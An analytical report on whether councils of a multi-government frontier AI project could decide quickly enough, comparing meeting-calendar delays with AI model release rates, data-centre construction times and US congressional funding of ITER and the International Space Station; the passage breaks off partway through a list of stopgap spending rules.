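# Can intergovernmental decisions keep up with frontier AI development?

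## What is being compared and how decision time is measured

A joint AI project is an organisation, owned or overseen by several governments, that trains frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Several groups have published designs for one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists developing frontier AI among the functions an international body might take on, and sketches an AI Safety Project similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a fuller blueprint, in which a board of national representatives sets strategy and the leadership runs daily business. The project would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Forethought's *What an international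 project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty under which countries would hold equity in the project and vote in proportion to it, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

The closest thing to such a project so far is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with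 private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. This funding is a small fraction of what the Centre for Future Generations thought necessary.

The question is whether member governments could make decisions quickly enough for a joint AI project working at the frontier, if one existed. The private companies it would compete with release stronger models every few months and order computing capacity one to three years ahead. Governments are used to annual budgets and seven-year financial frameworks, and they govern international organisations through councils of member-state representatives, which may meet only a few times a year. Even people who design such institutions have doubts. Ho and colleagues warned that rapid progress would make it difficult for an international body to set safety standards that keep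 up, and Forethought lists bureaucracy, and falling behind competitors as a result, among the main drawbacks of an international project.

Whether intergovernmental decisions can keep up with frontier AI development depends on two lengths of time. Decision time runs from when a matter arises to when there is a binding decision that can be acted on. Required response time is how long a decision can take before it loses most of its value. Decisions are too slow only when decision time exceeds required response time.

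A slow body can therefore be fast enough. A council that needs ten months to decide can choose the site of a data centre in time if the project won't order it for two years. The same council is far too late if engineers discover a dangerous ability halfway through training a model and need to know whether to continue. The comparison therefore has to be made separately for each decision, and a general verdict that governments are too slow for AI, or fast enough, means little. Required response time is also the less exact of the two quantities, because it depends on a judgement about how much a late decision is still worth. An extra computing cluster is still useful if it arrives two months late, but an order to halt a training run is worth nothing once the run has finished.

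### The five parts of decision time

Economists met a similar problem when they asked whether governments could react to recessions quickly enough to do any good. Milton Friedman, in a passage quoted in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), separated three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. For an intergovernmental body the middle lag hides too much, since a matter can sit still there for quite different reasons. Five parts serve better:

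1. Noticing: from the moment the matter arises until someone who can put it on the agenda knows of it.
2. Waiting for a meeting: until the body with the power to decide takes the matter up, plus the gap before a second reading if the rules require one.
3. Deliberating: the discussion itself, and any further rounds that members need because they do not agree.
4. Obtaining money or ratification: until treasuries release the funds, or national parliaments approve what their governments have signed.
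5. Carrying the decision out: until staff have turned it into the instructions, contracts or detailed rules that people can act on.

Decision time ends when the order is placed. Lead time is the time from ordering something to being able to use it. It includes the construction of a data centre, which would take as long if a single company had placed the order. The stages of a decision can overlap. Diplomats negotiate while they wait for a meeting, and finance ministries sometimes start work before a vote, so adding up separate estimates can overstate the total.

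American legislation suggests that decision time should include the period after the vote. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) examined almost 350 US laws from four decades, each of which gave the Department of the Interior new power to make rules, and measured how long the department took to issue a draft rule. The gap ranged from a few months to many decades. The median was just over a year for laws that granted narrow authority, and the breadth of the grant was a key factor in the timing. A council that votes for "appropriate safeguards" and leaves the content to staff may therefore vote early but still be late in settling what the safeguards are.

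The 7-1-7 target in public health is an example of measuring response time in stages. It gives health authorities seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify those responsible, and another seven to complete seven early response actions. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applies the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Officials used records to date each milestone and noted what had caused delays. The median times were six days for detection, less than one for notification and eight for response. Although these medians were close to the target, only 11 of the 41 events (27%) met all three limits, and the slowest detection took 157 days.

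Most of the delays in detection (25 of 41) arose in clinics and communities, often because health workers did not suspect the disease, while delays in notification and response arose most often at district or state level. Speed also varied by disease. Early response took a median of three days for viral haemorrhagic fevers and 31 days for diseases such as measles and polio. The countries chose the events themselves, so the percentages do not describe outbreaks in general, but the method of recording a date for every stage to find which takes longest can be used elsewhere.

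Small failures add up in a process with several stages. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covered 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Authorities detected 85% of them on time, notified 73% on time and responded to 83% on time, but only half of the events met the whole target. That is close to the 51% obtained by multiplying the three rates. By the same arithmetic, a body that finished each of five stages on time in 85% of cases would finish all five on time in only 44%. If only the total time matters, this figure slightly understates the body's performance, because a quick stage can make up for a slow one.

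### Waiting for the next meeting

Of the five parts, waiting for a meeting is the one that a calendar alone can predict. Let a council meet every T months, and let papers be due L months before each meeting. The moment that counts for a new matter is then the deadline for papers, and deadlines, like meetings, fall T months apart. A matter that arises at a random moment is equally likely to land anywhere between two deadlines. It waits T/2 on average for the next one, and almost the full T if it has just missed one. After the deadline comes the fixed stretch of L months to the meeting itself. Hence:

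average wait = L + T/2

longest wait = L + T

With meetings every six months and papers due one month ahead, the average wait is 1 + 3 = 4 months and the longest is 1 + 6 = 7 months. If the rules require a second reading at the following meeting, that adds six months, for an average of 10 months and a maximum of 13. The table shows the same calculation for other meeting schedules, with L fixed at one month.

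| Months between meetings | Average wait | Longest wait | Average with second reading | Longest with second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

More frequent meetings save the most time when a decision needs several readings. Meeting every three months instead of every six saves a month and a half on a decision with one reading, but four and a half months on a decision with two. Because of the deadline for papers, nothing can reach this council in under a month, however often it meets.

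An average wait can mislead when there is a deadline. Suppose a decision can wait at most five months. The council that meets every six months has an average wait of four months, but its waits are spread evenly between one month and seven, so a third of matters would wait too long.

Uneven calendars make the average wait longer than the formula gives. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni, 2021) gives the average wait for passengers who arrive at a bus stop at random as half the mean interval multiplied by (1 + CV²), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Regular buses have a CV of zero, so the average wait is T/2, the lowest possible. Irregular buses lengthen it because a random arrival is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If the council's meetings are alternately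 four and eight months apart, the mean interval is still six months, but the average wait rises from 4 months to about 4.3 and the longest from 7 to 9. A long summer recess also lengthens waits in this way.

The formula assumes that the council holds no special sessions and takes no votes by correspondence between meetings. Many organisations can do one or the other, and for them the formula overstates the wait. It also assumes no delegation, meaning a standing grant of authority from member states to an executive, board or technical committee. Matters that the project's director may settle alone do not have to wait for the council, and both detailed designs rely on this. The Centre for Future Generations would leave daily decisions entirely to the leadership, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give countries other than the United States a meaningful say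 over only a small number of questions, partly to limit bureaucracy. Finally, the formula assumes that members agree as soon as a matter comes before them, so it understates the wait when they do not.

Random arrival is also an assumption, and it fits some of a project's business poorly. Staff know months ahead when a training run is due to start and can have the papers ready on the day of the deadline, which cuts the wait to L. The full calendar delay applies only to unexpected matters.

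### Slow calendars, disagreement and deliberate delay

An international body may take a long time to decide because its meeting schedule is slow, because its members disagree, or because delay was deliberately built in as a safeguard. Complaints about slowness often fail to distinguish these causes. One way to separate the first two is to ask whether the body would reach a decision if it could meet tomorrow with every paper ready. If it would, the schedule is the obstacle. If members would only repeat their positions, the obstacle is disagreement, and meeting monthly would not resolve it.

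Much of the trouble with AI diplomacy would remain even if decisions were made faster. Chatham House, the London policy institute, attributes the failure of international cooperation on AI largely to rivalry between the United States and China, consensus rules that weaken texts until everyone can accept them, and the lack of agreed facts about risk. The United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that open confidential models to outsiders. Chatham House adds that the UN is too slow to keep pace with the technology. But it is discussing agreement among rivals on rules for everyone. Members of a joint AI project would already have agreed to build something together, so their disputes would probably be narrower, though they would still have some.

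Disagreement also causes longer delays when meetings are further apart, because each failed round adds a full interval between meetings. If members need four meetings to settle a question, the council that meets every six months takes 22 months on average from the day the matter arose, while one that meets every two months takes eight.

Deliberate delay is different again, because removing it may do harm. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Posner and Gersen (2007) argue that legislatures do and should restrict the timing of laws, both to limit "agency problems", where representatives serve themselves instead of the people they act for, and to correct faults in how assemblies deliberate. For instance, the compulsory second reading in the example above adds six months, but it gives members who were rushed or misinformed a chance to notice. The Centre for Future Generations proposes something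 similar for its project. It specifies in advance the levels of AI capability at which new checks would come into force, and accepts that these checks may reduce efficiency.

A pause in development is also a deliberate delay, but it lengthens the required response time and leaves decision time unchanged, because less changes while governments talk. Forethought thinks that the ability to stop for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is improving very fast. The pause has to be long enough for governments to reach a decision. Another proposal in Forethought's series would have the United States halt frontier development for one month, once AI crosses defined thresholds, and convene other countries to draft treaties. A council that asks for its papers a month ahead could at best begin its first discussion as that month ended. Somebody must also decide to order the pause, and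 that decision has a short required response time.

Deliberately delaying when a rule takes effect can even help secure agreement. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* takes up a suggestion by Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal that lawmakers who would reject a difficult reform today may accept it if it takes effect later. This is useful but risky for a joint AI project, because a rule that starts in two years may apply to models quite unlike those its drafters expected.

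A chosen delay can also be a tactic rather than a safeguard. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, who studies how US agencies time their regulations, notes that observers usually blame procedure or incompetence for a late rule, when officials may have slowed it for strategic reasons. A member state could do the same in a council by asking for another study or legal opinion, and nobody could tell from a table of dates whether the request was tactical or cautious.

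## Private AI developers: models, training runs and data centres

How soon a joint AI project needs decisions from its council depends largely on how fast its private competitors move. These companies improve their best models within months, but take years to build the data centres used to train them.

### How often a clearly better model appears

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, publishes an index that combines scores from many tests into a single scale of general capability. The index covers 62 models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released between January 2025 and mid-August 2026, or one every nine or ten days. This rate overstates the pace a council would have to match, because many of the 62 are smaller, cheaper or lightly revised versions of other models. OpenAI released 28 of them, including three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) on the same day.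 The table includes only releases that beat the developer's previous best score.

| Developer | Releases that beat its previous best | Average interval | Shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb 2025), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sept), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June) | 59 days | 12 and 87 days |
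| OpenAI | o3 (16 Apr 2025), o3-pro (10 June), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct), GPT-5.2 Pro (11 Dec), GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb 2026), GPT-5.4 Pro (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 Pro (23 Apr) | 53 days | 28 and 65 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan 2025), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 2.5 Pro update (5 June), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug) | 114 days | 66 and 175 days |

Even this shorter list exaggerates progress. Only 11 of the 62 models set a record across all developers, and three of those did so by less than a point, when the 90% confidence interval around a top score is typically four to six points wide. A new flagship is not always an advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, each scored slightly below its developer's earlier best.

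Counting model generations, meaning clear steps up in frontier capability, requires a stricter test. One test is that a model must score at least five points above the last step, roughly the width of that confidence interval. Starting from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, only three models pass: GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The gaps between steps, counting from o1, are 7.7, 4.1 and 4.4 months. The threshold is a choice, and lowering it to three points gives five steps over the same period, about one every three months. With the five-point threshold, a council that meets every six months would face about one new generation per meeting.

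The frontier on the index rose by about six points a year until the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch fits a straight line to the record-setting models only, so minor releases do not affect the slope. The index covers public models, and developers sometimes have stronger ones that they have not released.

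### How long a training run takes

Evidence on the length of training runs is thinner. In a worked example, Epoch AI uses a two-month run on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at 30% of the chips' peak speed comes to about 10²⁴ operations. Frontier runs are now far larger. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses any chip's computing power in H100s). At the same 30% of peak speed, that would take a little over six months:

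5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 193 days

The estimated run length depends on the inputs, and twice as many chips, or twice the effective speed from each, would halve it. Epoch adds that runs could get longer over time. Two to six months is therefore a reasonable working range. A run of that length could start and finish while a new matter waits for a council that meets twice a year, where the wait can be as long as seven months.

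### Renting, buying and building computing capacity

Computing capacity moves more slowly the more of it a developer wants. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated lead times for each scale of investment.

| What the developer does | Investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Builds a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
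| Builds a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrades a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Builds a new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimate for renting assumed hundreds of chips or a few thousand, which Google Cloud let customers reserve with between six hours and three days of notice. Much larger rentals have since become possible. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with SpaceX to use all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that Epoch AI estimates at 276,000 H100-equivalents and $12.9 billion. Renting on this scale lets a developer skip construction, but only if someone else has already built the site and is willing to rent it out. The owner of Colossus 1 also makes the Grok models, so Anthropic is renting from a competitor. A joint AI project that needed chips quickly might also have to rent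 from a competitor.

Epoch estimates that chip purchases take half a year, based on cases such as Meta's six-month expansion of a research cluster by 10,000 chips. If a developer needs a new building with power and cooling, one to two years is typical, though xAI finished Colossus 1 in a reported 122 days by converting a former Electrolux building.

Very large sites need about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for around a million US homes, and supplying it becomes a separate project. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Developers save time by generating power on site. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will burn natural gas on site to avoid long queues for a grid connection. Generating power this way probably makes the sites more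 expensive. Large sites also open one building at a time, so the first chips can be working long before the whole site is finished.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compared the largest American sites and found that the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though some of the end dates were still projections. Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible, and by then the developer has already chosen the site, found the money and signed contracts. The full lead time, from order to use, is therefore longer than this range. Some preparation can overlap with the decision, since Epoch AI points out that a developer can start applying for permits before it has the funding. A joint project could do the same if its council allowed it.

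### Two sites from cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs the history of Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Power here means IT power, the electricity the computing equipment itself can draw.

| Date | State of the Abilene site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
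| 26 September 2025 | First building operates | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | Two buildings operate | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | Four buildings operate (estimate) | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle reports six of eight buildings delivered | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | All eight operate (estimate) | 824 MW |

The first building took 16 months and the whole site took 29. The developer, Crusoe, had planned on two years. In November 2025 Epoch expected the site's total power, including cooling and other overheads, to pass one gigawatt in July 2026. Since the finished campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts, it probably passed that mark with the seventh building, between September and November, two to four months late. Even close observers had trouble dating the progress. In April 2026 Epoch counted four buildings as operational, but it later moved the dates for the third and fourth to late May after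 Oracle indicated that only 200 megawatts was running.

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was built faster but fell behind schedule by a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to the end of February 2025 and the first 239 MW of IT power to October, under eight months later. xAI projected one gigawatt of total power within 12 months. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 MW. Epoch put IT power at 490 MW in early April and 946 MW in mid-June. Total power is normally 20–50% higher than IT power, so the site crossed one gigawatt between those dates, 13 to 16 months after construction began.

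Meta's Prometheus may have fallen further behind schedule. Epoch AI had expected it to pass 1 gigawatt in May 2026, but its latest ranking lists 676 megawatts of IT power, or between 0.8 and 1.0 gigawatts in total. All these figures are uncertain because Epoch infers much of the capacity from cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate.

Announced dates are therefore optimistic by a few months, even for companies that can decide quickly and spend freely. A council's delay would add to this slippage. A council that meets every six months needs four months on average to take up a matter, which would add about 14% to Abilene's 29 months and about 30% to the time Colossus 2 took. Money is a harder limit than delay, since Abilene cost an estimated $31.2 billion, close to the Centre for Future Generations' entire budget for the first three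 years of its proposed project.

A council that wants frontier computing capacity also has to plan for what the frontier will be when its site opens, because the frontier will advance during construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a site designed to match today's record and finished in two years would open with less than a tenth of the record capacity at that time. The sites now planned suggest somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI projects that the record will rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the new site would open with about a fifth of the record capacity.

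In a 2025 analysis, Epoch expected growth to slow for this reason. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year to lead times, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The forecast was for a developer's total stock of chips, not its largest site, so evidence from single sites cannot refute it. A slowdown would help a slow council somewhat, because its competitors would also wait longer.

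### What six months of delay costs in capability

At 14 points a year, the capabilities index rises roughly seven points during a six-month delay. That is about the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

A second estimate is based on developers that are actually behind. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points. At that rate of two points a month, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 12 points instead of seven.

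The two figures differ mainly because Epoch measured the lag in time more leniently than the gap in points. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the test scores many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, so a near-tie was enough. The eight-point gap is the plain difference between scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the strictly higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

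Eight points over six months is close to the trend's seven, which is within the gap's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The 12-point figure comes from dividing a strict measure by a lenient one, so it is a poor guide to the rate of progress. But Epoch thinks its estimates may understate how far behind open-weight models are, partly because these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

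A project that stops for six months while everybody else continues loses seven points. A joint AI project would lose less from most late decisions. If the council is late in approving a data centre, researchers can still improve their methods on the chips they have. But if it is late in approving the start of a training run, and nothing else can proceed, the project loses close to the full seven points.

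### Faster progress at Anthropic

All of this assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, but there is evidence that it has sped up. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

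The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

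Epoch's public scores allow a crude check of whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by June 2026, or about 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. Much of that speed-up comes from one model, Claude Fable 5. Without it, the series ends twelve days earlier with Opus 4.8, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

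The public frontier as a whole had not doubled its pace by August. Epoch's straight line fits the records up to June 2026 well, and no model beat Fable 5's score in the following two months. A doubling is best treated as a serious possibility for the leading developer, and a factor of 1.4 as a more cautious figure for the industry. The table applies both multipliers to Epoch's trend of 14 points a year. This probably overstates the faster cases a little, because Epoch's trend already includes part of the period in which METR found acceleration.

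| Delay | At 14 points a year | 1.4 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (average wait if the council meets every six months) | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 months | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 months (average with a second reading) | 12 | 16 | 23 |
| 13 months (longest with a second reading) | 15 | 21 | 30 |

At double speed, a five-point step would come about every two months instead of every four, so a council that meets twice a year would face about three steps between meetings. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment.

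Index points are an imperfect measure of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. A project that fell 14 points behind on the index might be less far behind in practical work.

### Committing compute before the model is known

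Faster research does little to shorten construction, because substations and gas turbines still have to be delivered and installed. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. If models improve twice as fast while construction takes as long as before, they will improve twice as much between the day a developer orders a site and the day it opens.

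Leading models improve a great deal in the time it takes to build a data centre. When workers began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, the top model on Epoch's index was GPT-4o, at 128.8 points, and OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model. GPT-5, which scored 150, came out before the first building opened, and by the time the last two were ready the record was 162.5 or higher. Nobody could have specified in 2024 which models the site would train. Five of the other Stargate sites broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Epoch expects them to be complete at the end of 2028. At 14 points a year, the record would rise 42 points in three years, which is more than the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.

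Developers can commit to computing capacity before deciding what to train because chips and power are useful for almost any model, and because they can transfer capacity they do not need. For example, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. A joint AI project would have to commit in the same way. Its council would approve an amount of computing power, a location and a budget two or three years ahead, based on a forecast. It would decide what to train there much later, and would have months, perhaps only weeks, to make that decision.

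## US annual appropriations: ITER and the International Space Station

If the United States belonged to a joint AI project, the project's council could vote to order computing capacity, but only Congress could approve the American share of the money, and it usually decides on spending one year at a time. The US fiscal year is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. Both ITER and the International Space Station have depended on this annual decision. Congress has twice cut ITER's money by more than half, and in 1993 the space station survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote.

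### From authorisation to payment

The United States funds an international project in four steps. First, an authorisation law permits an agency to take part but provides no money. Congress passed one for ITER in 2005 and reaffirmed it in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). Second, a separate appropriation law lets the agency spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year. Third, the agency obligates the money by signing a contract or making another commitment that legally binds the government to pay. Finally, the agency pays suppliers as they do the work.

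The last two steps can be years apart. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows that by the end of fiscal 2024 Congress had appropriated $2.91 billion for ITER and the department had obligated all of it, but the work done by then had cost only $2.39 billion. The remaining $520 million would cover about two years of work at the 2025 pace. Such a backlog lets suppliers continue existing orders after a budget cut, so the cut mainly affects new orders and cash payments to the international organisation.

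A president cannot bypass these steps by making a promise. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if a law appropriates it, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. One Congress also cannot stop a later one from changing its spending laws. The country's debts to its partners remain, however. The other six members joined ITER by treaty, while the United States joined through an agreement that Congress approved by ordinary legislation, which is also binding. *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER* (Ambrose, 2016) reports the Department of Energy's warning that leaving could cost more than $2 billion, because a member that withdraws still owes its share of construction. If Congress skips a payment, the United States still owes the money, but its partners cannot make it pay on time.

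### ITER's American funding since 2007

The table gives the US budget for ITER as the Congressional Research Service calculates it, in millions of 2023 dollars.

| Fiscal year | $ million | Fiscal year | $ million | Fiscal year | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 90 | 2013 | 162 | 2019 | 156 |
| 2008 | 37 | 2014 | 255 | 2020 | 280 |
| 2009 | 180 | 2015 | 192 | 2021 | 265 |
| 2010 | 189 | 2016 | 147 | 2022 | 248 |
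| 2011 | 109 | 2017 | 62 | 2023 | 242 |
| 2012 | 140 | 2018 | 146 | 2024 | 240 |

The budget rose or fell by more than 20% in 10 of the 17 year-to-year changes. It has been much steadier since 2020, when it peaked at $280 million.

The cut for fiscal 2008 came in December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement took effect. The administration had requested $160 million (about $230 million in 2023 dollars). According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the request promised that the United States would be a "full partner". The House and Senate bills had both funded the fusion programme in full. But President Bush insisted on lower total spending, and Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown* (2008) describes the last-minute cuts Congress made to reach his total. The final law gave nothing for the contribution to ITER and $10.7 million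 for related research, and it barred the department from moving other fusion money to fill the gap. The table's $37 million, in 2023 dollars, was about $26 million at the time. That is about $15 million more than the December law provided, roughly the amount ITER received from an emergency spending law in June 2008.

In January 2008 Raymond Orbach, the department's under secretary for science, wrote to ITER's director-general that the United States would defer its cash contribution, postpone some design and research, and not begin ordering hardware with long lead times. It would keep its staff at ITER and its seats on the committees. *USDOE Reacts to ITER Funding Cuts* (2008) prints the letter in full. *Impacts of H.R. 2764, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008*, a summary of the budget's effects on the department's science programmes, was blunter. It stated that the US "defaults on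 its commitments" and forecast up to 40 layoffs.

The partners' public reaction was mild. A European Commission spokeswoman told Physics Today that the EU trusted the United States to find a way to honour its commitment. Stephen Dean, who led the trade group Fusion Power Associates, expected little financial effect because ITER was just starting and would not need the money that year.

US funding for ITER fell again in fiscal 2017, this time because of opposition to the project itself. Congress had withheld cash, though not equipment, since fiscal 2016, according to AIP. The Senate's appropriators wanted the United States to leave ITER, but the House resisted, and Congress provided $50 million for 2017 ($62 million in 2023 dollars). In December 2017 ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, warned in Washington that the cuts could delay the reactor, as *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over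 US budget cuts* (2017) reports. By 2018 the United States was $65 million behind on its cash payments, according to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project*. Congress then provided $122 million for fiscal 2018. Bigot said in ITER's *US science budget* that this should prevent any delay that year, but the law did not address the cash missing from 2016 and 2017.

A faster appropriations calendar would not have prevented either cut. Both chambers had supported ITER in 2007, but it lost its money in a dispute over total spending. The 2017 dispute was over priorities, and Lamar Alexander, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible, had said that funding ITER would take money from American projects he considered more important, including new supercomputers. A joint AI project would also compete for funding with domestic laboratories, and probably with domestic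 AI companies.

It is harder to show that the cuts delayed the reactor. The Department of Energy lists funding constraints among many reasons for changes in its own costs and schedule. The Congressional Research Service blames ITER's delays on the difficulty of the engineering, the division of work among partners, management problems, cost overruns and the pandemic. By May 2024 the United States had delivered 60% of its planned hardware. ITER's date for full operation, which eventually moved to 2039, had by then slipped so far that the other delays could absorb a lost year of American orders, slack that a project buying AI chips would not have.

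### The space station vote of 1993

On 23 June 1993 the House voted 216 to 215 to reject an amendment by Representative Tim Roemer that would have ended the space station programme. Canada, Japan and several European countries had signed an agreement to build the station with the United States five years earlier. That agreement made each partner's financial obligations subject to the availability of appropriated funds, so the partners had accepted in writing the risk that funding could be withheld.

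One more vote for the amendment would not have ended the station at once, because the amendment was to an authorisation bill and the Senate would also have had to agree. The House voted separately on the appropriation five days later and kept the station by 220 to 196. Opponents tried repeatedly to end it during the 1990s and lost each time.

The day after the narrow vote on the station, the House voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Congress cancelled it that October, after spending about $2 billion. The collider had attracted little foreign money, whereas the station had signed partners, and Russia joined them later in 1993. Foreign partners may therefore make a project harder to cancel. But two cases are too few to establish this, and the station also had contractors in many more states.

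### What agencies can do under a stopgap

Congress often fails to pass its regular appropriations by 1 October. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues funding, usually at the previous year's rate. The Defense Department has worked under stopgaps in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to *Defense Budget* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO corrected this figure in February 2026.

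Fiscal 2027 also began under a stopgap. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 in early August and the House 370 to 48 at the start of September, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026), and President Trump signed it. By then, the House committee had advanced all 12 of its regular spending bills, while the Senate committee had released none. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. In late November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that members expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. If Congress passes nothing, agencies without funding must suspend nonessential work.

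The text of the current stopgap, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), contains four rules that matter for an international project:

- Section 101 continues spending at the 2026 rate.
- Section 104 forbids agencies to start or resume any project that had no funds in 2026. For the Defense Department, section 102 also forbids higher production rates.
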